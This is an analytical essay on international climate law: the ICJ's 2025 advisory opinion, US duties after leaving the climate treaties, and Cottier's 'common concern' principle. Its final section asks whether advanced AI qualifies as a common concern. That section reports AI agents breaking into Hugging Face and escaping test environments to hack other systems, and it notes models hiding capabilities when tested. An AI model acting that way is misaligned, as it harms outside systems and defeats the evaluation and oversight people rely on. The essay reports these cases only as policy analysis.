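The Court said that a state breaks the law when it fails to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, though emitting them is not unlawful in itself. This failure may include producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidising them. A state is also responsible if it fails in its own duty to regulate private companies. To end a breach, a state may have to revoke the laws or administrative decisions that constitute it.

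Reparation is much harder to obtain than an order to stop. A claimant can establish that another state broke the law without proving damage, but it must prove damage to get compensation. It must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and its loss. The Court divided this into two questions. The first is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a series of heatwaves, which scientists can often answer. The second is how far one state, or a group of states, is responsible for the resulting damage.

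The Court rejected both the argument of some participants that the second link is impossible to prove and the argument of others that courts should presume it. It noted that data exist on each state's current and historical emissions, that an injured state may bring a claim against one polluter without suing all the others, and that a court can divide responsibility among several. If the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum. A claim is therefore possible in principle, but an island that had lost a harbour to rising seas, for example, would still find it very hard to gather the evidence.

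### Did the phrase "common concern" do any of the work?

Uhm argues that the Court turned common concern into a legal principle with concrete consequences. She counts eleven uses of the phrase and relies mainly on paragraph 308. In that paragraph, the Court first calls climate change a common concern, then says that states must cooperate because cooperation is "a pressing need and a legal obligation". She takes the second statement to follow from the first.

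The order of the opinion counts against her argument. The Court established the duty to cooperate some 165 paragraphs before paragraph 308, on the basis of the Charter, the 1970 declaration, environmental instruments and state practice. It did not use the phrase "common concern" there or when it established the duty to prevent harm. Both duties would remain, with the same content, if the first sentence of paragraph 308 were deleted.

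The phrase "common concern" is also missing from two places where a new legal principle should appear: the Court's list of principles that guide the interpretation of climate change law, and the conclusions on which the judges voted. The five principles on the list are sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities, equity, fairness between generations, and precaution. The Court also considered the principle that the polluter should pay, but left it out.

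Uhm has some better evidence. In explaining why states should share technical knowledge, the Court cited both the complexity of climate change and "its status as an issue of common concern". The phrase is thus one of two reasons for something that diligence requires. She also points out that the Court linked the phrase to the wide range of conduct covered by the General Assembly's questions, which includes what private companies do. That link helped the Court decide how broad its answer should be, but it did not create an obligation.

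The phrase "common concern of humankind" had its clearest legal use in paragraph 440, where it supported the right of every treaty party to complain. It was probably not essential to that conclusion. The Court had already recognised a right of this kind under the conventions on torture and genocide, based on the common interest those treaties protect, although their preambles do not use the phrase. The treaty reasoning does not apply to complaints against a non-party. The Court based the right to make those complaints on states' common interest in the atmosphere, which does not depend on the wording of a treaty preamble.

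The result is close to Kirgis's 1990 proposal that every state should have the right to complain, but the Court did not treat the General Assembly's label, "common concern", as the source of that right. Uhm is right that cooperation on the climate is now a matter of law as well as diplomacy, but the law is customary. The Court used the label mostly to explain why that custom matters.

### What the United States would still owe after leaving

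The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its withdrawal from the climate convention is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The convention, which every other UN member has joined, requires a year's notice to leave, so the United States remains bound by it until then. The United States also never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Paragraph 315 therefore already covers it, and would cover it more fully once it left the convention.

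The United States may lawfully leave the convention, because the convention provides for withdrawal. Leaving would end its duties under the convention, but not its responsibility for any breach committed while it was a member. Its duties under customary law would continue, and they would be demanding, since the Court expects most from states with large resources and large contributions to climate change.

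A court would next compare American conduct with that of the treaty members. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, reported in November that the United States had sent no delegation to the annual climate conference for the second year in a row and was no longer trying to reduce its emissions. It had also cut support for climate research and stopped funding to help vulnerable countries cope. These four facts correspond, in order, to the opinion's points about sustained cooperation, measures to limit emissions, the search for scientific information, and help for others.

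Emissions results also bear on the question, though less directly. Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) describes a UN report that found that growth in G20 emissions slowed in 2025, with the United States as the major exception. The UN report also raised its estimate of warming this century, if countries keep their pledges, by 0.3 degrees, to 2.6 degrees. Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) gives the American change in policy as a major cause. But due diligence concerns effort, so one year of poor figures would prove little without the policy change behind it.

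On this evidence the United States is not cooperating in a way equivalent to a treaty member, so it would have to show that it is meeting its obligations. It could point out that its emissions are well below their 2005 level, and that California and other states have climate laws. These laws would help its case, because international law treats the conduct of any government body within a country as the country's own. But the federal government would also have to explain how encouraging more fossil fuel production fits a duty to use all the means at its disposal to prevent harm. It is hard to see a convincing answer, although the Court has made no finding about the United States.

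If Switzerland then complained, without claiming any loss of its own, it could demand that the United States end the breach, guarantee not to repeat it and compensate the states that had suffered. Vanuatu could seek compensation for itself if it proved that American conduct had contributed to damage there. Neither could expect to bring the case before the International Court of Justice, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986. Under the climate convention's disputes clause, going to the Court depends on states' declarations accepting its jurisdiction, and the United States would be leaving the convention anyway.

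### The vote in the General Assembly

The opinion is only advisory, so its reception matters. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, considers it robust and stresses that the judges were unanimous on the entire operative part. Governments were divided when the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion on 20 May 2026, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. Firmin (2026), in *UN Climate Resolution*, describes the Trump administration's concerted campaign to block the resolution.

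The UN General Assembly's resolution on the opinion, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of States* (2026), calls it an "authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". One paragraph calls on all states to meet the duties of prevention and cooperation, and the next calls on parties to the Paris Agreement to meet their treaty obligations. Like the Court, the Assembly kept the duties of states outside the climate treaties separate from those of the parties. It also repeated the finding that states owe the customary duties to everyone. The resolution does not use the phrase "common concern".

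The American delegate rejected almost all of the Court's position on states outside the climate treaties (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026). She called it legally wrong to say that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate, and said that such a duty would interfere with each state's sovereign right to manage its energy policy. In her government's view, a state's climate obligations come only from the climate treaties. If that were correct, a state that left all of them would have no climate obligations. She did rely on the opinion's statement that states take on greater responsibilities as their economies and emissions grow.

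The United States might later present this as persistent objection. On the Court's account, the objection comes too late, because the Court said it was identifying existing law. The United States would answer that no customary rule on the climate has formed, so its objection is in time. Its lawyers had already objected at the Court's hearings in December 2024, when the United States was still in the Paris Agreement, arguing that the climate treaties were the clearest expression of what states had agreed to. The United States would find it much harder to reject the underlying duty not to harm other countries' environments, because it was the state that complained about the Trail smelter, and it ratified the climate convention, whose preamble repeats the principle.

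Saudi Arabia, which belongs to all three climate treaties, also objected. It proposed an amendment to the paragraph on customary duties, arguing that obligations bind states through the legal instruments to which they have consented. UN Transcripts records that Saudi Arabia withdrew this amendment before the vote and that Kuwait withdrew another. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) also reports only two rejections. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, of a youth group that campaigned for the opinion, write instead that the Assembly voted down all four amendments. They take the debate as evidence that a global majority sees climate obligations as part of the wider body of international law. Because Saudi Arabia withdrew its amendment, the Assembly never voted separately on the customary duties. The 141 votes for the whole package are good evidence that most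 governments accept those duties, but some may have voted for it while doubting that paragraph.

The resolution also asks the Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance compliance, due in the session that begins in September 2027. The report must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. The Assembly will return to the opinion in the following session.

### Use in other courts

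National judges have begun to cite the opinion, for example in a Dutch ruling that the government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026). In May 2025, the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights for a climate opinion. The request was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). Neither tests paragraph 315, because the Netherlands belongs to all three climate treaties and the African request concerns the duties of African states under their own human rights charter. No court has yet decided what a state outside the treaties must prove, or how much evidence would be enough.

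## Can common concern create duties by itself?

In 2025 the International Court of Justice found that states outside the climate treaties have duties to protect the climate, but it based those duties on existing customary rules on preventing harm and cooperating. Far fewer customary rules might apply to another global problem. If common concern could create duties by itself, a state would have duties on such a problem as soon as governments recognised it as a common concern, even without a treaty or a separate customary rule.

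Under current international law, calling a problem a common concern of humankind does not by itself create duties. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss specialist in international trade law, has spent more than a decade working out how it could, and his proposal is the most developed case for giving the label that effect.

### Why Cottier wants a new principle

States keep most of their bargains because each side gets something. One country lowers its tariff on cars, another lowers its tariff on wheat, and either can withdraw if the other cheats. But a state that closes its coal plants bears the cost itself, while every country shares the benefit, including those that go on burning coal. Economists call such benefits global public goods. Cottier, in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, argues that this difference explains why international law has done fairly well on trade, investment and (for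 a long time) nuclear disarmament, but badly on climate change and biodiversity. He accepts that calling the last two common concerns did not solve either problem.

Cooperation sometimes works without new principles. *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change* (Cottier, Aerni and colleagues, 2014) describes the treaty on the ozone layer as reasonably successful. The treaty dealt with a small group of gases, substitutes were available, few companies stood to lose, and poorer countries got help with the technology. But fossil fuels power most of the world economy, so the paper calls the prospects of solving climate change through cooperation alone "dismal".

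Cottier therefore wants common concern to become a legal principle with duties of its own. He published a first outline in 2012. In the 2021 summary of his chapter on the principle, Cottier and Ahmad describe three duties: to cooperate, to act at home, and to act against states that benefit from others' efforts without making their own.

The duty to cooperate would require states to consult and negotiate openly and in good faith. Zaker Ahmad, who wrote his doctorate under Cottier, goes further in *WTO Law and Trade Policy Reform for Low-Carbon Technology Diffusion* (2021), arguing that the talks must end with a specification of what the participants should do. The Court's 2025 opinion requires sincere efforts to agree but no treaty. Ahmad's version is hard to apply because no state can make negotiations succeed on its own. If a conference collapses after two blocs have rejected each other's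 reasonable offers, it is unclear who has broken the duty.

The duty to act at home, called "homework", would require a state to carry out what it has already agreed to and, where there is no agreement, to take measures of its own within its means. These measures could affect conduct abroad. Cottier (2012), in *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*, explains that a state normally needs a sufficient link to its own territory before it regulates what foreigners do. For example, a competition authority may act against a foreign cartel because the cartel raised prices in its market. Under his principle, it would be enough for the measure to help address the common concern. A government could then act against highly polluting production methods abroad without showing that they had harmed anyone at home.

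The duty to act against free riders is the most radical. If a state could contribute but chooses not to, other states would have to take proportionate countermeasures as a last resort. States that lack the means to contribute would be exempt. Cottier's early versions were more cautious. In 2012 he wrote mainly of a right to act abroad, and saw an obligation emerging only where civilians face mass violence, with the 2011 intervention in Libya as the first case. By 2021 he had extended the obligation to common concerns generally. It is a little weaker than it sounds, because Cottier accepts, in a passage that Ahmad quotes, that action will often be unsuitable or impossible. Governments would then have to consider their options and answer for their choice.

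### Which problems would qualify

A problem would count as a common concern under the principle only if it threatens, or could threaten, international peace and stability. Ahmad adds a test from economics, which is that each state must be tempted to leave the effort to others. Agreeing on a global technical standard would not qualify, because everyone gains by using the same one. Space research would not qualify either, because one country's work can be enough for all.

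This threshold would shorten the existing list of common concerns. Traditional music and crafts would no longer qualify, because their loss is unlikely to endanger world peace, and Cottier accepts that the phrase "common concern" has no normative role in the treaty on them. But the threshold includes potential threats, and almost any large problem could eventually endanger stability, so it excludes little. Cottier and his students have proposed or studied applying common concern to marine plastic, migration, human rights, monetary stability, inequality, food security and cyberspace.

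Cottier expects common concerns to emerge through "claims and responses", in which a government claims that a problem is a common concern and others accept or reject the claim by what they say and do. No institution would decide which problems qualify. Campaigners and scholars may start the process, but Ahmad thinks states must endorse the principle before it can become law.

States sometimes reject proposals to include common concern in a treaty. In the negotiations on the 2023 treaty on high-seas biodiversity, the International Union for Conservation of Nature wanted the general principles to include common concern, but the negotiators chose common heritage instead, as Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025) recount in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*.

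### A carbon price on imported aluminium

Ahmad gives an example of what the principle might change in practice. Suppose a country taxes carbon emissions at home and wants to charge imports in the same way. According to research he cites, producing a kilogram of aluminium can release from about 6 to 41 kilograms of greenhouse gases. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, the charge would be about 30 cents on the cleanest kilogram and a little over $2 on the dirtiest.

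The country would first have to show that the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allow such a charge. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a charge on imports equivalent to a domestic tax on a similar product, or on an article from which the import was made. Critics object that emissions are not an article from which aluminium is made. Ahmad replies that the tax ends up in the price of the product, and that energy is an input much like any other. WTO judges have not settled the question.

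The exporting country would then complain of discrimination. WTO members must treat "like" products equally, and metal from a smelter that runs on geothermal power is physically the same as metal from one that runs on coal. Judges compare physical properties, uses, consumers' views and customs classification, and the two kinds of aluminium match on most of these. If the charge discriminates, the importing country can rely on GATT's exceptions, such as the one for conserving natural resources, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use the environment as a pretext.

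Ahmad would use common concern to answer the complaint of discrimination. Dirty aluminium is cheap partly because its makers do not pay for the damage they cause. He argues that if governments have recognised that damage as a common concern, judges should see that the market was already distorted and that the charge restores fair competition. The principle would also give the conservation exception more weight, though here he concedes that it is "not essential, but a useful tool nevertheless". In return, he would require a rich importing country to spend most of the revenue on cleaner technology for companies in developing countries. The European Union's carbon border levy, which has applied to aluminium, steel and several other imports since January 2026, has no such scheme. Russia began a WTO complaint against the levy in May 2025.

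None of this would oblige the exporting country to tax carbon. Its companies could pay at the border or sell elsewhere. Common concern might influence how judges read GATT, and Cottier and colleagues would oblige the importing country to use whatever trade powers WTO law already gives it. This would put pressure on the exporting country, which is outside the climate treaty, without giving it a new duty.

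Cottier and colleagues accept that a state acting on a common concern would still have to respect its treaties, including the WTO's rules against discrimination. They admit that governments would sometimes use common concern to protect their own industries, and they rely on WTO judges to identify those cases. That safeguard has been weaker since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum after the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can now often stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal.

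Countermeasures are also hard to reconcile with respect for existing treaties, since they are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Ahmad answers that states should first use any enforcement procedure in the treaty concerned. Whether they may go further would depend on that treaty.

### How much of this is already law?

The authors usually write of a "future" or "emerging" principle, but they sometimes slip into the present tense and write that common concern "obliges" states to act. Their conclusions are more careful. In 2014 Cottier and colleagues wrote that common concern did not yet imply any specific obligation beyond a general one to cooperate. Ahmad and Bogdanova are more cautious, noting that international legal instruments have not yet formally endorsed even the idea that the label creates a duty to cooperate.

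| Duty | Basis in existing law | What the authors would add |
|---|---|---|
| To cooperate | Treaties, and custom in certain fields | The duty would follow from recognition as a common concern, and cooperation would have to produce agreed tasks |
| To act at home | Treaty commitments, and the customary duty to take care not to harm other states | A positive duty to help solve the problem, with power to regulate conduct abroad without a territorial link |
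| To act against free riders | Lawful trade measures; countermeasures by injured states | A duty for every state that is able to act, whether or not it has been injured |

Ahmad explains the main step clearly. In the climate and biodiversity treaties, duties "co-exist" with the phrase "common concern". The new principle "turns this co-existence into causation", so that the duties would apply even without a treaty. The evidence from treaties and drafting debates supports only co-existence, and Ahmad does not claim that it shows causation.

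The proposal departs furthest from existing law in its treatment of countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission found that state practice was sparse and that uninjured states had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures in the collective interest, but it left the question open. States have since taken measures that resemble such countermeasures, for example when Western governments froze the reserves of Russia's central bank after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and lawyers still disagree on whether custom permits them. In 2025 the Court recognised a right to complain, but this does not settle whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Cottier would turn a disputed right into a duty, and Ahmad acknowledges that the law of state responsibility would have to change first.

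Ahmad and Bogdanova reassessed the idea in a book in Cottier's honour. Both were his doctoral students and their review is friendly, but they acknowledge that governments have returned to a stricter view of sovereignty, subsidised their own industries and neglected the WTO, and that nobody has formally extended common concern to human rights. They count the commission's decision to restore the phrase in its work on the atmosphere as strong evidence of acceptance, which is generous because the commission added that the phrase does not in itself create obligations.

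They also point to reporting rules under the Paris Agreement, which require countries that trade emission reductions to describe how each scheme reflects the preamble's paragraph on common concern and human rights. This is a real duty, but the parties created it by their own decision, and it applies only to parties that use such schemes.

Their best example is an April 2024 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights in favor of an association of older Swiss women, who argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. The judges drew on common concern to explain why an association could bring such a case. This expanded who could complain, but Switzerland's duties came from the European Convention on Human Rights, which it had joined. Weeks earlier, Switzerland itself had relied on common concern before the International Court of Justice to argue for a broader duty to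 prevent harm. Ahmad and Bogdanova expected the concept to affect the reasoning in the coming climate opinions too, but it played only a minor part in the International Court of Justice's opinion.

They answer the setbacks by arguing that dispute is a normal part of how a norm develops, and that a norm can survive rejection. This is true but insufficient. If acceptance shows that the principle is growing and rejection is a stage in its growth, nothing governments do could count against it. But in customary law, repeated rejection of a rule is evidence that states do not accept it as law.

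The 2025 opinion also makes the principle less necessary for climate change, because customary law already imposes a duty to cooperate and a demanding duty to act domestically. Cottier's principle would matter mostly for countermeasures and for problems that customary law barely addresses, which are also the areas where the principle has the least support.

### Have global problems outgrown consent?

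Cottier's proposal is part of a wider argument that states now depend on one another too much for each to choose its own obligations. The German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat made this argument in a series of lectures, *Obligations Arising for States Without or Against Their Will* (1993). Every new state, he argued, is bound from the start by a few basic rules it never chose. Those rules give it its standing as a sovereign equal, so it can hardly keep that standing while rejecting them. This is persuasive for the ban on aggression or the rule that states must keep their treaties, but less so for a rule such as a limit on emissions, because a state's sovereignty does not rest on any such limit.

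In his 1994 lectures, *From Bilateralism to Community Interest in International Law*, Bruno Simma, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, traced a move away from bargains between pairs of states towards values that no state may treat as its own affair. As Ahmad and Bogdanova point out, he also saw the paradox of building community interests on a system designed for bargains, and he wanted concrete principles, institutions and rules to overcome it. For Simma, a community interest exists where there is a consensus that certain values matter to all and international law recognises this. This definition describes the outcome of lawmaking, so it gives little support to the idea that a shared problem can create law by itself.

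In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti suggests that states once resembled separate mansions but are now more like flats in one crowded building. Each government controls a share of the world's resources and makes decisions that affect foreigners who have no vote. He concludes that each government should hear those foreigners, weigh their interests and explain its decisions. It should also accommodate those interests, at least where its own people would lose nothing by it.

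Cottier has a similar view of sovereignty. A state exists to provide peace, security and welfare for its people, and because it cannot protect them from climate change alone, cooperation is part of its job. Ahmad and Bogdanova report an objection from the legal theorist Martti Koskenniemi, that governments have little use for a kind of sovereignty they must first justify to somebody else. This explains why governments resist the theory, but it does not show that it is wrong. Benvenisti's duties are modest enough to survive the objection, but they do not depend on calling anything a common concern.

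Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014), which Cottier cites on the failure of cooperation, offers less support for the proposal than its title suggests. Krisch takes seriously the complaint that a system in which every state can refuse is bad at supplying global public goods. But he found that, in practice, formal international law had moved away from consent much less than this complaint would lead one to expect. Powerful states had often bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral pressure, which suggests that power has weakened the role of consent more than any law of the community has.

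### A duty to do what?

A state that accepted Cottier's principle could still ask how much it had to do, because recognising a common concern does not fix any state's share of the work. Cottier and colleagues answer that legal principles are always general and that courts can give them content. Their model is the law on maritime boundaries, in which the International Court of Justice and arbitral tribunals developed the vague idea of equity into a method for drawing boundaries over several decades. They suggest that something similar could work for the climate, with a country's share depending on the competitiveness of its polluting industries and its level of development, and not on its past emissions.

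The comparison is helpful but limited. In a boundary case, a court usually draws one line between two states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Dividing up the work on climate change involves nearly 200 states, many of which have not accepted any court's jurisdiction over the matter. Many developing countries would also reject the proposed formula, since they regard past emissions as the main reason rich states should do more.

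Some lawyers try to fill the gap with obligations *erga omnes*. Ahmad writes that the legitimacy of countermeasures would depend on showing that a refusal to cooperate, or to act at home, breaches such obligations arising from common concern. But this assumes the obligation he needs to prove. He recognises the difficulty, reporting that specialists broadly agree that the community of states has a responsibility to deal with common concerns but are sceptical about dividing it into duties that one state can enforce against another.

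Cottier has a better reply for part of his proposal, because some duties do not depend on settling each state's fair share. A state can attend talks, publish its data and answer its neighbours' questions even while states disagree about how much each should do.

### Who may speak for humankind?

The French lawyer Prosper Weil raised a more basic objection in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He was writing about attempts to rank some international rules above others in the name of the international community. Somebody has to decide which rules should rank higher, and Weil expected a small group of states to decide for everyone else. Any state might then appoint itself the community's avenger and present its own policy as law.

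No body has the authority to make a binding declaration that a problem is a common concern. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, and a single veto can block the Security Council. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution that treated climate change as a matter of international security. India also voted against it, arguing that climate change should be dealt with in the climate talks, where all countries have a say. Since governments could not agree that even climate change belongs before the Council as a security threat, Cottier's threshold would not be easy to apply to newer problems.

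Cottier can reply that under "claims and responses" no single state speaks for humankind. One state makes a claim, and the claim fails if the others reject it. This meets much of Weil's objection, but it makes the process closely resemble the ordinary formation of custom. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that, in Cottier's view, the principle preserves the importance of consent and does not compel any state to subscribe to it. A state that rejects the principle would therefore owe nothing under it unless it became customary law. Even then, a persistent objector could claim an exemption. Cottier could avoid this result by no longer requiring consent, but somebody would then have to overrule the objecting state, and he would again have to answer Weil's question of who.

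### Selective enforcement

Ahmad concedes that only a few rich countries can credibly threaten sanctions, so giving every state the same formal power to impose them could make inequalities worse. He also notes that critics in earlier disputes over trade and the environment spoke of "eco-colonialism". Cottier himself predicted in 2012 that measures by large powers would meet opposition, resistance and perhaps retaliation.

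Cottier's favourite example illustrates the problem. From 2012 the European Union extended its emissions trading scheme to flights to and from Europe, including the parts of those flights outside European airspace. Cottier calls this encouraging because it helped bring governments to negotiate at the UN's civil aviation agency, which adopted a global scheme in 2016. Before that, however, China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU retreated by limiting its scheme to flights within Europe. Unilateral action can start negotiations, but large states can resist it in ways that small ones usually cannot. Ahmad also repeats a criticism that the European rules took too little account of the situation of developing countries.

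Under the proposed safeguards, a state would have to give notice before acting, respect proportionality, take account of the target's level of development and submit to judicial review. Making enforcement a duty is also meant to help, because a government with only a right to act tends to use it when that suits its interests. In 2012 Cottier accepted that states would act in some cases and not in others, but argued that failing to save lives in one place is no reason to let people die in another. This is a good answer for a rescue but a weaker one for trade sanctions, because the state that imposes them may profit from keeping out a competitor's goods.

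A duty to enforce also requires states that are able and willing to act on it. Ahmad and Bogdanova consider sanctions against states that refuse to transfer clean technology to developing countries, and find them hard to carry out because the large economies that could impose them are also the main sources of the technology. These economies would not punish themselves, and poor countries could not realistically do it. The duty would therefore work least well where poor countries have the most to gain from it.

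### What weaker states would lose

Consent gives every state, however small, the same formal power to refuse. Antony Anghie shows in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) how European powers used supposedly universal standards of civilisation to deny that power to the peoples they colonised, and he argues that the pattern outlasted the empires. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are suspicious of intervention in humanity's name for similar reasons. At their 2000 Havana summit, the leaders of the Group of 77 rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. In the Rio Declaration, adopted in 1992 alongside the climate and biodiversity conventions, governments agreed that states should avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside the importing country's jurisdiction.

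The usual reply is that consent protects strong states at least as well as weak ones. The United States has little to fear from Vanuatu, whereas Vanuatu suffers when large emitters refuse to accept limits. Vanuatu led the campaign for the 2025 opinion, so not all developing countries want consent to be decisive. But Vanuatu asked a court to state the law that applies to every country, including the richest. Cottier's duty to take countermeasures would leave enforcement largely to states with big markets, which is much riskier for a small country.

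Consent also gives people a way to hold their own government to account. A parliament can debate a treaty before approving it, and voters can punish the politicians responsible, but they cannot vote out the international community if it imposes a duty without their state's consent. Yet islanders who lose their homes to rising seas cannot vote out the foreign governments whose emissions contributed to the loss, so relying on consent alone leaves them without any say.

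Benvenisti's approach deals with this conflict better than Cottier's. A government that has to disclose what it is doing, consult those it may harm and give reasons loses little of its freedom to decide, and outsiders get a hearing they would not otherwise have. A duty to accept a particular limit on emissions, or to impose sanctions on a neighbour, would take far more control away from a country's voters, and governments did not agree to such duties when they put "common concern" into their treaties.

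## Does advanced AI fit the idea of a common concern?

Advanced AI fits the idea fairly well. Its most serious risks could reach countries that had no part in creating them, and no government can fully protect its people on its own. AI would also pass Cottier's loose test of a potential threat to international peace. It fits less well than climate change does, because scientists disagree much more about how likely the worst harm is, and because AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, a single resource that every country shares. Governments have often expressed concern about AI's risks, but no treaty or General Assembly resolution appears to call those risks a common concern of humankind.

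### Evidence that the harm could cross borders

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. In its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the panel warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People with little expertise could use AI for cyberattacks, financial manipulation or the misuse of biotechnology. Developers could also lose control of highly autonomous systems, because nobody has a reliable method for keeping them under control. In a 2026 press release from the panel, its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is a weaker claim than predicting that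 it will.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). An agent is software that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a real system had now met all three conditions that together could cause humans to lose control of an AI system: it has the wrong goal, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking other systems, and that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies.

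The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of harm crossing from one organisation to another than of harm crossing a border, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States. The panel claimed only that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. But harm that can spread between organisations can also spread between countries, because breaking into a computer is no harder when it is abroad. In 2017, attackers used Ukrainian accounting software to release the NotPetya malware, which disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk and many other firms around the world without any advanced AI. An AI agent that spread in a similar way could do serious damage abroad, even if the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

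### Doubts about catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of the claim that AI threatens humanity as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They accept that AI can do harm but consider catastrophe from misaligned systems speculative.

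*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines how anyone could estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers count past accidents, and astronomers can work out the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but for AI there is no comparable past event and no such theory. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 percent, about an eighth of that, and months of argument hardly brought the groups closer.

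These estimates and essays predate the 2026 incidents, which both sides can cite. The breach weakens the objection that agents defy their instructions only in artificial experiments. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, the kind of ordinary failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to learn from. In its brief, the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

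The industry is also divided. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, so their views are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

States can call a problem a common concern before it is certain. The General Assembly applied the label to climate change in 1988, two years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In that report, scientists wrote that they were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. But they understood the physics and had thirty years of direct measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. AI researchers have neither an agreed theory of how a catastrophe would happen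 nor a comparable record of measurements. The case for calling AI a common concern therefore rests more on precaution. The UN panel calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because by the time governments have the evidence they want, it may be too late to act on it.

### AI and climate change compared

| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Every country, including those that emit almost nothing | Potentially every country, through computer networks, disease or financial markets |
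| Need for joint action | No state can stabilise the climate alone | One careless state could undo the precautions of the others |
| Agreement among scientists | Nearly complete on the cause | Broad on the weakness of safeguards, poor on the likelihood of catastrophe |
| Measurability | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | No agreed unit of risk |
| States whose conduct matters | Nearly all, but large emitters most | For the most capable systems, chiefly the United States and China |
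| Private developers or emitters | Millions of companies and households | A handful of companies |
| Benefits forgone | Cheap fossil energy, which other sources can increasingly replace | Gains in medicine, science and income, often without a substitute |

The most practical difference is that AI is harder to measure. A government can estimate another country's carbon emissions from its fuel use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that the companies being evaluated design most AI safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. A model may also have memorised the answers to a public test, or recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Without an agreed measure, states will find it hard to compare one another's efforts, or even to agree on which systems are dangerous.

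A shared scientific account would help with this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, took climate change as its model and argued that such an account is an important first step towards collective action. The UN panel on AI now has a role similar to the climate panel's, though it is only about a year old and its first full report is due in 2027.

Far fewer states matter for AI than for climate change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. Together they produced 94 of the year's 107 notable models. The same two countries emit a little under half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. An agreement between the two could therefore accomplish a great deal on AI without the other 190 or so governments, but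 not on climate change. This weakens the case for calling AI a task for all states, although people everywhere would still be exposed to the risk.

The number of states whose conduct matters may not stay small. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and alter them. The developer can then neither monitor the model nor withdraw it. The conduct of any state with enough computers to run such a model therefore matters.

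Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. AI can still fit the label, because private companies also burn most of the coal and oil, and international law already expects states to regulate them. But governments usually understand power stations much better than they understand the newest AI models. The US federal government has so far relied partly on the companies themselves. The Brussels Times reports that President Trump gathered executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

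The benefits of AI are also a reason for caution about restricting it. The UN panel's examples include a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and eye screening for over 600,000 people in India. Both are specialised tools, however, and an agreement on the most capable general-purpose systems need not restrict them. It is harder to judge the loss of discoveries that only a more powerful general-purpose system would have made.

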